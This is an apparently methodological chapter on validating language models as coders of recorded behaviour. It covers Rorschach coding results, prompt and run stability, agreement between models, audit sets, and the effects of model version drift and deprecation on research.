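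### A complete validation, from single responses to outside measures

None of these studies followed the model's codes through to a result that someone would use. A validation published in the journal *Assessment* in 2026 did so for one code from the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Assessors mark a response as "morbid content" if it includes something damaged, such as a butterfly with a broken wing, or something sad, such as an unhappy dog, and then add up the marks for each person. The material was written transcripts, but as in the counselling study, many small yes-or-no decisions add up to a total.

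The researchers began with 60 responses, half of them morbid according to trained assessors, and used these only to choose a model and improve the prompt. They tried nine models and dropped three that did not return usable answers. GPT-4.1 agreed most closely with the assessors, with a kappa of 0.72, but they chose the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini because it cost 80 per cent less. They then read its mistakes. For example, early versions of the prompt led it to mark any mention of fire or an explosion, so they added a rule that some object must be damaged. They stopped changing the prompt when the remaining mistakes were mostly cases on which people might reasonably differ.

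The real test was to run the model three times on a separate collection of 2,176 responses from 84 patients, in which morbid content was as rare as it normally is.

| Level | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | Model and assessor | Kappa 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Single response | Assessor's marks that the model found | 79 to 81% |
| Single response | Model's marks that the assessor shared | 69 to 73% |
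| Total per patient | Model and assessor | ICC 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Total per patient | Model's runs with one another | ICC 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Total per patient | Correlation with questionnaire scales, model | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Total per patient | Correlation with questionnaire scales, assessor | 0.54 to 0.65 |

The model was right about 95 per cent of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 91 per cent of the time.

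The model did worse than people on single responses. Earlier studies of assessors found a kappa of 0.90 for experienced coders and 0.81 for students. The model's kappa was about the same as the 0.72 that one of those studies found for a set of codes with 30 per cent random error. On totals, the model's ICC of 0.94 to 0.95 was as good as the figure for experts. Many of its errors cancelled out when the researchers added up the marks, but not all did, and it gave patients an average of 2.6 to 2.7 marks, compared with the assessors' 2.4.

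The model's totals are therefore good enough to stand in for an assessor's in a study that compares patients. It is less suited to a clinician who wants to discuss particular morbid responses with a patient, because the assessor had not marked about three in ten of the responses that the model marked.

The last two rows of the table address validity. The patients had also completed a long personality questionnaire, and earlier work had shown that patients who give more morbid responses score higher on its scales for depression, anxiety and similar distress. The model's totals showed the same pattern. The correlations are not typical, because the researchers deliberately used patients who had approached both tests in a similar way, a group in which the link was already known to be strong. But the comparison between model and assessor is fair, because both sets of correlations come from the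 same patients. The model's correlations were slightly higher on every scale, which may be chance with only 84 patients. The researchers sensibly treat this as a sign that the codes mean the same thing when the model assigns them, and not as proof that the model codes better than people.

The counselling team could do the same if clients filled in a short form after each session about how well the counsellor had listened. If Anna and Ben's interruption counts are higher in sessions that clients rated poorly, the model's counts should be too. This check can catch mistakes that the coders and the model share, which measuring agreement can't. If they were all counting friendly murmurs as interruptions, the link with the clients' ratings would probably be weak or even reversed.

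The model provider's filter for offensive content at first blocked several dozen responses. After the researchers had it switched off, four or five responses in each run still came back without a code, some of them because of sexual or violent content. Counselling sessions about abuse or self-harm might lose segments in the same way, and the missing segments would not be random. The team should count and report the segments without a code.

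### Scores that are too good

The Rorschach researchers never looked through the model's mistakes on the 84 patients, because they wanted to keep that collection as a clean test for later. They did not even adjust the prompt to recover the few missing responses.

Even when development and test material are kept apart in this way, test items can leak into development. For example, a codebook may illustrate a rule with a clip that later turns up in the test. Parikh avoided this by testing on transcripts that had supplied none of the codebook's examples. A researcher may also run both replacement tests with several margins and report the combination that the model passes. In the worked example, raising the margin from 0.15 to 0.20 turned a failure into a pass. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the model version, prompt, settings, test, margin and threshold before anyone runs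 the model on the test segments.

Leakage can also happen before a team begins. Companies train language models on public material, which may include well-known coded datasets along with their codes. A model might then reproduce codes from its training data. Calderon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments. They tried to reduce the risk by using mostly recent, little-known datasets, and one that is available only on request, but they did not measure how much leakage affected their results. Users of commercial models usually can't find out what was in the training data.

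A high score on a public collection is therefore a reason to try a model, but not evidence that the model can replace a coder on new recordings. The counselling team has an advantage over most, because its sessions are confidential and no model should have been trained on them. It can keep that advantage by not publishing the test segments or their codes for as long as it may need them to test another model.

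## Testing the effect of prompt wording, repeated runs and choice of model

The replacement tests use a single set of codes from the model coder. If the team ran the same model again, reworded the prompt or switched to another model, some of those codes would change, and a model that had passed might fail. The team can count the changes without any human codes, so it can run this check early and cheaply.

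### Why the codes change

Repeated runs with the same prompt and recording can produce different codes because the software selects each answer according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the more likely answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, so a segment with a 0.8 probability of "yes" still gets a "no" about one time in five. At 0, it always picks the most likely answer. Even then, the probabilities can vary slightly between runs, because graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and the rounding can differ. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, this can change the code.

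Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o the same question about two business descriptions 100 times. The probability that it would choose the first description ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this spread. But at that setting the model would have chosen the first description every time, because its probability never fell below 0.5, so a model can give identical answers across runs even when it is quite uncertain.

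*Wording and layout* affect how much each part of the instructions influences the model's answer. In the same experiments, rearranging the clauses of the question shifted the probability by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. Asking for ten ratings in one request instead of ten separate requests changed many of the ratings, and so did listing the criteria in a different order. The counselling team therefore has to choose whether to put "interrupts", "asks an open question" and "nods" into one prompt or three, and keep to that choice. Irrelevant information also had an effect. A note that a famous investor backed one of the businesses moved the probability by about 12 points compared with the same note about an unknown person. The counselling team should therefore not tell the model which counsellors took the listening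 course.

*The choice of model* had the largest effect when the question stayed the same. Six models judged the pair of descriptions 20 times each. One chose the first description every time and another chose it 15 per cent of the time. These experiments used one or two short texts, so they show that such shifts can happen but not how common they are across a whole collection.

Each kind of variation resembles a test of human coders, but only up to a point.

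| What the team changes | Closest human test | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it repeats the run | Stability: Anna codes the same segments twice | The model doesn't tire or rethink the category between runs, and a low temperature makes it repeat itself |
| The wording or layout | One coder uses two versions of the codebook | A reproducibility test does the reverse, with different people and one codebook |
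| The model | Reproducibility: Anna and Ben code separately | Models learn from overlapping material and may make the same mistakes |

### Measuring prompt stability

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent codes are across repeated runs and prompt wordings. They run one prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and treat each run as a coder. Alpha across all the runs shows how repeatable the codes are, and alpha for each run and the one before it shows whether the codes change from one run to the next. Then a separate program paraphrases the prompt in ten ways, and each version counts as a coder. They raise the program's own temperature in 25 steps. The paraphrases stay close to the original at low temperatures but drift away from it or stop making sense at high ones.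 The instruction on answer format stays the same throughout.

Suppose the counselling team runs one prompt five times on 200 segments. The model answers "no" every time for 176 segments and "yes" every time for 16. Of the remaining eight, four get "yes" three times and four get it twice. On average, two runs agree on 97.6 per cent of segments, and alpha is 0.87.

Barrie and colleagues add a bootstrap interval, but their software resamples individual codes. Each text has thirty codes, which are mostly the same, so nearly every text appears in every resample and the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about which texts were sampled. The counselling team should resample whole sessions instead.

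They applied the score to twelve coding tasks on six collections of text, using GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. With a fixed prompt, most tasks were highly repeatable. The least repeatable was guessing how someone voted from a short profile that left out party and ideology. Results were less stable when the prompt was paraphrased. In seven of the twelve tasks, alpha fell quickly below 0.8 or varied widely even when the paraphrases were still close to the original. The seven were both versions of three tasks (attitudes to Donald Trump, the tone of news articles, and what survey respondents saw as the country's most important issue) and the voting task with short profiles. Sorting party manifestos into left and right was not among them, nor was the voting task when the profiles included political views.

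A team can't reliably predict which codes will be unstable from how hard they seem. Barrie and colleagues expected populist language to be harder to code than a senator's party, but neither is on their list of unstable tasks. They also expected short news articles to be easier than the full set, but the short articles did badly.

Two of their follow-up checks help to explain a low score. For the most important issue, much of the disagreement came from answers that did not follow the requested format, and the codes were highly stable once those answers were removed. For the short voter profiles, removing such answers did little, and a newer model, GPT-4o mini, was about as unstable as GPT-3.5. The profiles did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A counselling team would have the same problem if it asked a model to code nods from a transcript.

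### Twenty ways to ask the same question

An unstable prompt also makes published accuracy hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell whether the chosen wording happened to work unusually well. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts for the same task, ten formal and ten conversational. Two small, older models used them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a number, a place or a person, with the temperature at 0 and the layout unchanged. Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 39 to 76 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the answer type, and worst when asked what kind of answer somebody would expect to the question.

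Liu also had the models rate the truthfulness of 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale, and concludes that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because prompts with similar scores often produced different ratings for the same statement. Scores hardly varied between prompts when near misses earned partial credit. But when only identical ratings counted as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46 to 71 per cent of statements, and accuracy was about 30 per cent.

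Taking a majority vote across prompts helped with the first task. For GPT-4o mini, agreement was about 0.71 on average between single prompts, nearly 0.9 between votes of five prompts, and 0.95 between votes of ten. All the groups came from the same 20 prompts, so groups of ten probably shared several prompts, which alone would raise their agreement. Accuracy also rose by about 9 per cent with ten prompts. However, Liu warns that when a model has a consistent bias, voting makes the wrong answer more consistent too.

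Both studies used written text and short prompts. A page-long codebook gives the model more guidance, but it also has more places where a paraphrase can alter a rule. For recordings, the evidence about repeated runs and different models is much better than the evidence about wording.

### Agreement within a model and between models

Pipal and colleagues ran 50 news videos twice through six input routes, using the same graphics processor and identical settings, including a temperature of 0. Depending on the model, 97.3 to 99.8 per cent of the codes were the same both times. All nine codes for a video matched in 81 to 98 per cent of cases.

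For a rare code, such as interruptions that occurred in 6 per cent of segments, 97.3 per cent agreement would give an alpha of only 0.76, and 99.8 per cent would give 0.98. In a session of fifty segments, the less repeatable model would change more than one code on average between runs, which is a lot when there are only three interruptions to find. The more repeatable model would change an average of one code in every ten sessions. Pipal and colleagues pooled nine codes, so the rate for any single code could be higher or lower. They also transcribed the speech and extracted the on-screen text only once. A team that uses speech recognition should repeat that step as well.

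The six models agreed with one another much less than each agreed with itself. The next table compares the alpha among the six models, treated as coders and each given frames with audio, to each model's agreement with the human codes.

| News code | Six models with one another | Individual models with the human codes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 0.70 | 0.31–0.60 |
| Asks viewers to go to another site | 0.64 | 0.28–0.81 |
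| Conflict | 0.63 | 0.48–0.67 |
| Domestic, foreign or no particular place | 0.61 | 0.43–0.70 |
| Asks viewers to interact on TikTok | 0.37 | 0.38–0.57 |
| Voices other than the journalist's | 0.37 | 0.24–0.62 |
| Tells how many people are affected | 0.27 | At most 0.41 |

A study of written interviews found a smaller gap between how well a model agreed with itself and how well different models agreed with each other. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models from five companies code 13,166 passages from interviews about working life, three times each. Alpha between a model's own runs averaged 0.76 to 0.92 when it used a codebook it had written, and 0.78 to 0.91 when all the models used the same one. Alpha between models using the shared codebook was 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the interview topic. Many of the models ran at a temperature of 1, which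 would make their repeat runs less alike than those in the video study. The study also counted two models as agreeing when both left a passage uncoded.

### Why copies of a model are not independent coders

A majority vote among three coders can be more accurate than a single coder. If each coder is right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right when all three are right (0.85³ = 0.614) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325), which is 94 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right 85 per cent of the time, the same as one coder. Running one model twice and a second model once is no better than using the first model alone, because the two copies outvote the second model whenever it disagrees.

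Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose all the models misjudge the same 10 per cent of segments and make unrelated mistakes on the rest, and each is right 85 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of three models is then right about 89 per cent of the time, and a vote of a hundred could not exceed 90 per cent.

Repeated runs of one model share the same training, prompt and interpretation of "interrupt", so a vote among them removes only the variation from sampling and rounding. Different models are more likely to make different mistakes, but their training material overlaps, so using models from several companies may not help much. In Tamme and colleagues' study, the average alpha was about 0.71 among four Anthropic models and 0.68 among four models from four other companies. An Anthropic model had written the shared codebook, which may account for some of that small difference.

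The first row of the news table suggests that the models make some of the same mistakes. When coders' errors are unrelated, their kappa with each other is roughly the product of their kappas with the truth. On bad news, no model's alpha with the human codes exceeded 0.60, so unrelated errors would put agreement between the models at roughly 0.4 or less, but it was 0.70. The median model also coded bad news in about 60 per cent of the videos, compared with 33 per cent for the human coders. The models seem to apply a broader definition of bad news than the codebook's. If so, a majority vote among them would repeat the mistakes.

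Mistakes in the human codes could produce the same pattern, because models that were right would all be marked wrong on the same cases. But two trained coders had an alpha of 0.91 on this code in the pretest, so human error is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The counselling team can measure shared errors on development segments that have reference codes. Suppose 100 of them contain an interruption and two models each miss 20. If the misses were unrelated, both models would miss about four segments. If they both miss the same 15, a vote will correct few of those errors. The team should make the same count for segments without an interruption, and someone should listen again to the segments that every model got wrong in case the reference code is wrong.

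### How many prompts, runs and models to try

For a code with a single answer, such as yes or no, Camuffo and colleagues suggest at least three prompt wordings, ten runs of each and one model. They prefer three to five wordings, twenty runs of each and two models. These designs produce between 30 and 200 codes for each segment. They offer the numbers as defaults and say that simulations are still needed to find the best combination.

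Their numbers need adjusting for the counselling study. Twenty runs suit a study of one pair of texts at a temperature of 1. With several hundred segments and a temperature of 0, most repeat runs would return codes the team already has. Five wordings, three runs and three models would give 45 codes a segment, or 18,000 requests for 400 development segments. With open models, that would again cost about 20 dollars. The plan has five steps.

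1. *Write the five wordings.* Different people should write them, because Liu's 20 prompts all came from one person and may understate how much wording varies. Each version must keep every rule in the codebook. A trained coder should check that they still mean the same thing, as with any rewritten definition.
2. *Run every wording on every model three times, using the same segments and input route.* Use the settings planned for the real coding, including how much the model reasons before it answers. In a test on 60 passages, Tamme and colleagues found that reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised its alpha between runs from 0.76 to 0.82, while switching off reasoning made no difference to another model.
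3. *Remove or repair malformed answers and count them.* Otherwise they can look like disagreement about the code.
4. *Separate the sources of disagreement.* Compare pairs of codes for the same segment that come from different runs, then pairs that also differ in wording, then pairs that differ in model but not in wording.
5. *Compare how often each wording and model says "yes".* If one version marks 5 per cent of segments and another marks 9, the difference is a shift in the definition, and averaging will only produce a figure in between.

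The fourth step might give these results, with interruptions marked in about 6 per cent of segments.

| What differs between the two codes | Disagreement | Alpha | Increase over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 1.0% | 0.91 | – |
| Run and wording | 2.5% | 0.78 | 1.5 points |
| Run and model | 4.0% | 0.65 | 3.0 points |

Here the choice of model adds twice as much disagreement as the choice of wording. If the two effects were additive, pairs of codings that differed in run, wording and model would disagree on 5.5 per cent of segments. A much higher figure would mean that some wordings suit one model and not another, so the team could not choose the wording and the model separately.

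The team needs a separate table for each code, because a model that does well on open questions may do badly on interruptions. In Pipal and colleagues' comparison, the choice of model by itself accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in macro-F1, but the way models differed from one code to another accounted for 16 per cent.

Camuffo and colleagues also calculate kappa between models and get an average of 0.03, using repeated judgements of a single pair of descriptions. With only one pair, kappa can be near 0 even when two models largely agree, as it would be if both preferred the first description in 85 per cent of independent runs. Researchers need to calculate kappa and alpha over many different segments to find out whether coders can tell the segments apart.

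### When to take a vote and when to repair the codebook

A vote is useful when disagreements are scattered and go in both directions. If most of them arise between wordings, the team can submit each segment with three or five wordings and take the majority answer. Camuffo and colleagues combine the codes first across runs, then across wordings and finally across models, so that a model with ten runs doesn't count for more than a model with three. The whole procedure is then the model coder, so the team has to put the voted codes through the replacement test, not the codes from any single model, wording or run.

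When kappa between models is below 0.6, Camuffo and colleagues recommend a method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each coder's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives reliable coders more weight. The usual version assumes that coders' errors are unrelated. If most of the models make the same mistake, the method will treat the one that disagrees as unreliable. A team with human reference codes can avoid this by weighting or choosing models by how often they match those codes.

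When agreement is below 0.4, Camuffo and colleagues would hand the cases to people or revise the design, and if models keep disagreeing, they would re-examine the definition. But models may disagree even when the codebook is clear, for example because one of them handles overlapping speech poorly.

A small test with human coders can distinguish between these explanations. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the model's exact instructions to two people who know the subject but did not help to make the reference codes. Their error rate indicates how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. To estimate that part, the paper multiplies the model's error rate by the human error rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If people and model are each wrong on 10 per cent of segments, half of the model's errors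 are attributed to the task and half to the model. Because the calculation uses only the rates, it gives the same result whether people and model got the same segments wrong or entirely different ones. The counselling team should therefore also check which segments each of them got wrong.

| Pattern on the unstable segments | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeat runs differ | Near-ties, sampling or rounding | Lower the temperature or vote across runs |
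| Wordings differ, fresh coders agree | The prompt, or a model that is easily swayed | Find the phrase responsible, vote across wordings, or try another model |
| Models differ, fresh coders agree | At least one model is unsuited to the code | Keep the model that matches the human codes |
| Wordings, models and fresh coders all differ | An unclear definition or missing information | Add a rule to the codebook or supply more of the session |
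| Models agree, but not with the human codes | A shared mistake, or faulty reference codes | Listen to the segments again; a vote won't help |

Suppose most of the unstable segments are ones in which the counsellor finishes the client's sentence, and the fresh coders disagree about them too. Voting would give each segment a definite code but hide that nobody had decided what the code means. The team should write a rule for completed sentences, have Anna and Ben recode the affected reference segments, and rerun the stability test on new development segments. It should settle the wording, the settings and any voting rule before comparing the two groups of counsellors, so that nobody can pick the version with the most convenient result.

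## Repeating the validation when the model version changes

Every check so far applies to one version of one model. If the counselling team records another hundred sessions next year and sends them to the same service with the same prompt, a different version may code them. Human observers drift too, but a team knows when it has replaced a coder, and it may not know when the service has changed the model.

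### Replacement and version drift

Companies usually replace a model openly, releasing a successor under a new name and announcing the date the old model will stop working. The team has to change the name in its software, so it can't miss the switch.

*Version drift* is a change in a model's output while its name stays the same. The company may have changed its hardware setup, the default settings or a safety filter without changing the model itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives two examples from company documents. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. A stricter filter could leave more segments without a code.

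A provider can also redirect requests for an old model to its successor. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has sent all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini counts this as replacement, because a different model handles the requests, but notes that Google disclosed the change in its release notes and not in the responses. A team that doesn't read the notes can't distinguish the replacement from version drift.

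Providers deliberately change which model a general name such as "gemini-flash-latest" refers to. That name referred to one model in January 2026 and another by May. A dated name such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" refers to a fixed version, or *snapshot*, so it is safer for research.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. According to Facchini's summary, they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. A new version does not always behave differently, however. A later study of 18 biases in managers' decisions found GPT-3.5's answers largely consistent between an early and a late version. Because both studies compared different versions, they could not show whether a single dated snapshot stays the same.

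### One snapshot tested a year apart

Facchini tested this with investment decisions. On 14 September 2025, four models each received 5,400 requests to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The comparison showed, for example, how much more a model invested in graduates of Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in graduates of less famous universities.

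Exactly a year later, Facchini sent identical prompts to the same GPT-4.1 snapshot, then again five weeks later. The table gives five of the nine effects the study measured, as fractions of the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
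| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005), but which individual effects changed is less clear. When Facchini treated each request as a separate observation, the first four in the table had changed significantly. However, the requests used only 36 founder names. In a stricter test of whether the result would hold for other names, no single effect had changed significantly after correction for nine comparisons. Between September and October 2026, no effect changed detectably.

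The records from the first year also do not show which model answered. No bill for GPT-4.1 survives from that month, so the only evidence that the snapshot was used is the program that sent the requests. Even if the snapshot did answer, we cannot tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted another one. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after collecting both years' data. The study is therefore good evidence that something changed while the model's name stayed the same, but weak evidence about what changed.

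Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster, with its preference for elite graduates rising from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. This change did pass the stricter test. The name the service reported with each response stayed the same throughout. The measurement was repeated only once, so the rise could reflect an unusual run.

Nobody could repeat the test in the same way on the other three original models. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026. In May, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Each successor showed a different pattern of effects from the model it replaced, though for these three the comparison also spans a year.

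These results do not show how much a model's codes for recorded behaviour would change. An investment decision has no right answer, so the study measured preferences, not accuracy. The input was a short text rather than a recording, and an amount in euros can register small shifts that would leave a yes-or-no code unchanged. GPT-4.1 decided to invest every time in both years, so the one yes-or-no answer in its test did not change. The lesson for the counselling team is that a fixed model name and an identical prompt do not guarantee the same output, and a team that has not recorded which version answered can't find out later.

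### How a new version can imitate a change in behaviour

Suppose counsellors interrupt in 20 per cent of segments, and this rate never changes. Of 1,000 segments, 200 contain an interruption. The old version has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it marks 160 of them. Its specificity is 0.95, so it also wrongly marks 40 of the 800 other segments. In total it marks 200 segments, or 20 per cent.

The new version has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the same specificity. It finds 180 interruptions and wrongly marks 40 segments, which gives an interruption rate of 22 per cent. A team that coded last year's sessions with the old version and this year's with the new one would conclude that counsellors now interrupt a tenth more often. With 10,000 segments from each year, the difference would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test.

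The new version codes interruptions more accurately, but its total is further from the truth. The old total was right only because 40 missed interruptions happened to cancel out 40 false ones. An improvement in the model can therefore distort a comparison over time as much as a fault can.

A version change does the most damage when it coincides with the comparison the study is making. If the team spends September coding all the counsellors who took the listening course and October coding all the others, a version change on 8 October looks like an effect of the course. Coding the sessions in random order spreads the effect of any change over both groups, and coding the whole collection within a few days makes a change during coding less likely.

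### Checking a new version with an audit set

An *audit set* is a fixed set of human-coded segments on which the team retests the model coder over time. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026), a position paper on using language models to label software records, recommends keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have coded with a kappa of 0.6 or more. Whenever the model version, prompt or settings change, the model would recode these items, and the researchers would check whether its agreement with the experts or the share of items in each category has changed. The paper does not test this procedure.

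For the counselling study it could work like this:

1. *Choose the segments.* The 400 test segments contain 102 interruptions. Once the replacement test is over, the team can take 100 of these and 100 segments without an interruption. From then on, nobody may use them to improve the prompt.
2. *Store the validated version's codes for them.* Run it twice, to learn how many codes change between identical runs.
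3. *Repeat the run when anything changes.* This includes the speech recogniser and the settings as well as the model. Because version drift comes without warning, the team should also run the audit set at the start and end of every batch of coding.
4. *Count the changed codes before looking at the human ones.* In Pipal and colleagues' repeated runs, at most about 3 per cent of codes changed, which would be five or six in 200. If 24 change, the model coder is no longer the same, whatever its accuracy.
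5. *Compare both versions with the human codes, segment by segment.*

Suppose the old version is right on 184 segments and the new one on 172.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 166 | 18 | 184 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The two versions coded the same segments, so the team should use a paired test. The exact McNemar test uses only the 24 segments on which one version was right and the other wrong, and excludes the other 176. If the versions were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be right on each of the 24. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then have a probability of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 11, and kappa with the human codes has fallen from 0.84 to 0.72.

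An audit set of 100 segments might have missed this. With the same proportions, 9 segments would be newly wrong and 3 newly right, and p would be 0.15. Such a result doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent. Even if 12 of the 200 segments were newly wrong and 12 newly right, the data would be compatible with a fall of almost 5 percentage points. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it can accept, then check whether the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size.

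The total also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In Facchini's study, switching to the new DeepSeek model widened the gap between elite graduates and others in how often the model invested, from 7 to 33 percentage points. When the model did invest, the extra amount it gave elite graduates fell from 30,400 to about 9,400 euros, so anyone who checked only the amounts would have thought the preference had shrunk.

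The next table shows two ways the counselling team's new version could produce 172 correct codes. The last row assumes that interruptions occur in 6 per cent of the collection and that the audit segments are typical of it.

| | Old version | New version misses more | New version marks too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions found, out of 100 | 86 | 74 | 86 |
| Other segments left unmarked, out of 100 | 98 | 98 | 86 |
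| Right, out of 200 | 184 | 172 | 172 |
| Share of the collection marked | 7.0% | 6.3% | 18.3% |

Both new versions have the same accuracy on the audit set, but one would lower the measured rate of interruptions by a tenth and the other would more than double it. False marks can inflate the rate this much because 94 per cent of the collection has no interruption. The team therefore has to compare the versions separately on segments with and without interruptions, and should apply the sampling weights before estimating the rate for the whole collection.

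If the new version does worse, the team can revise the prompt using the development segments. The new version with the revised prompt is a new model coder and needs its own replacement test. Most of the expense of validation is in the human coding, and the team can reuse Anna, Ben and Carla's original codes for this test. But if it tries several versions and prompts against those codes, it will need some new human-coded segments for the final test.

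### Keeping the old version, recoding, or coding an overlap sample

*Keeping the old version* is the simplest choice if the study is nearly finished and the model will stay available long enough, because it avoids a break in the data. If the company has announced when it will retire the model, the team should finish early enough to repeat any coding that reviewers may request.

*Recoding everything* with the new version also gives one consistent set of codes. It suits a study that will continue for years, if the new version passes the replacement test and the team still has the recordings. The fees need not be an obstacle, at least with an open model. But a team that has already seen the results from the old version could keep whichever set it prefers. It should use the audit set to decide, before it compares the two groups of counsellors again, and publish both sets of results.

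*Coding an overlap sample* means running both model versions on the same recordings. This connects the codes from the two periods when the team can't recode all the old material, perhaps because it had to destroy most of the recordings or because others have already used the published codes. The sample needs no human codes, so it can be much larger than the audit set.

Suppose both versions code the same 3,000 randomly chosen segments. The old version marks the behaviour as present in 600. The new version adds 75 segments to those and drops 15, for a total of 660. This raises the measured rate by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 22%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 1.4 to 2.6 points if the segments are independent. If the study's figures rise by 2 points between the years, the change of version is enough to explain the rise.

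The size of this shift depends on the true rate, so the team cannot subtract the same amount everywhere. If the new version detects an extra tenth of all interruptions, it raises the measured rate by 2 percentage points where the true rate is 20 per cent and by 4 where it is 40. The overlap sample therefore has to include both groups of counsellors and both periods. The team still needs the audit set, because the overlap sample cannot show which version is right.

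If the old version is no longer available, the team can still run the new one on recordings that the old one coded and compare the results with the stored codes. But the team can't find out how the old version would have coded this year's sessions unless it ran that version on them before the closing date.

### How much warning companies give

The next table compares the notice that companies promise with the notice they gave in a recent case. It combines information from the companies' own pages and Facchini's October 2026 survey of them.

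| Company | Minimum notice promised | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date, with no notice period on record |

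These notice periods are all shorter than a year, and many studies of recorded behaviour take longer than a year. Facchini also points out that the promises are not contracts. OpenAI may give less than six months' notice if safety or compliance requires it, but it gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, down from at least six months in an older version of the page.

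Google stated on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, Google gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. The studies of Estonian TikTok videos and of joint attention used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so anyone who reruns their programs today will get codes from another model, possibly without noticing. Requests to a retired model fail on Anthropic's service, and most fail on Google's separate cloud platform, which is inconvenient but keeps another model's codes out of the data.

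Providers can also withdraw other parts of the model coder. OpenAI will close its hosted Whisper model and several newer speech recognisers in February 2027, so a team that codes from transcripts may have to audit a new recogniser even if its language model stays the same. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature, and Google has marked that setting for removal. A protocol that specifies a temperature of 0 may no longer run as written.

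### Holding an open model locally

A team that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend this setup for projects that need strong reproducibility. To keep the model unchanged, the team has to preserve the exact weights, the software that runs them and the level of quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), because all three can affect the codes.

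Running a large model locally takes powerful graphics processors, a lot of disk space and someone who knows how to set it up. The model also has to pass the same tests as any other, because a fixed model that codes interruptions badly will keep doing so for as long as it is used.

A hosting company can withdraw an open model that a team rents from it, as Together AI did with DeepSeek-V3.1, but the team can run the same weights elsewhere. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models but acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

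A team that prefers a commercial model could also run a local one on a sample from every year. If the commercial model's count of interruptions rises this year and the local model's does not, the team should suspect the new version before concluding that counsellors behave differently, since the local model can't have changed.

### Faces and voices

Researchers may have to choose between a local and a hosted model on privacy grounds before they consider accuracy, as was the case for the autism assessments in Kommineni and colleagues' study. Fang and colleagues note that researchers may have to run a model locally when they cannot send sensitive or restricted data to a third party.

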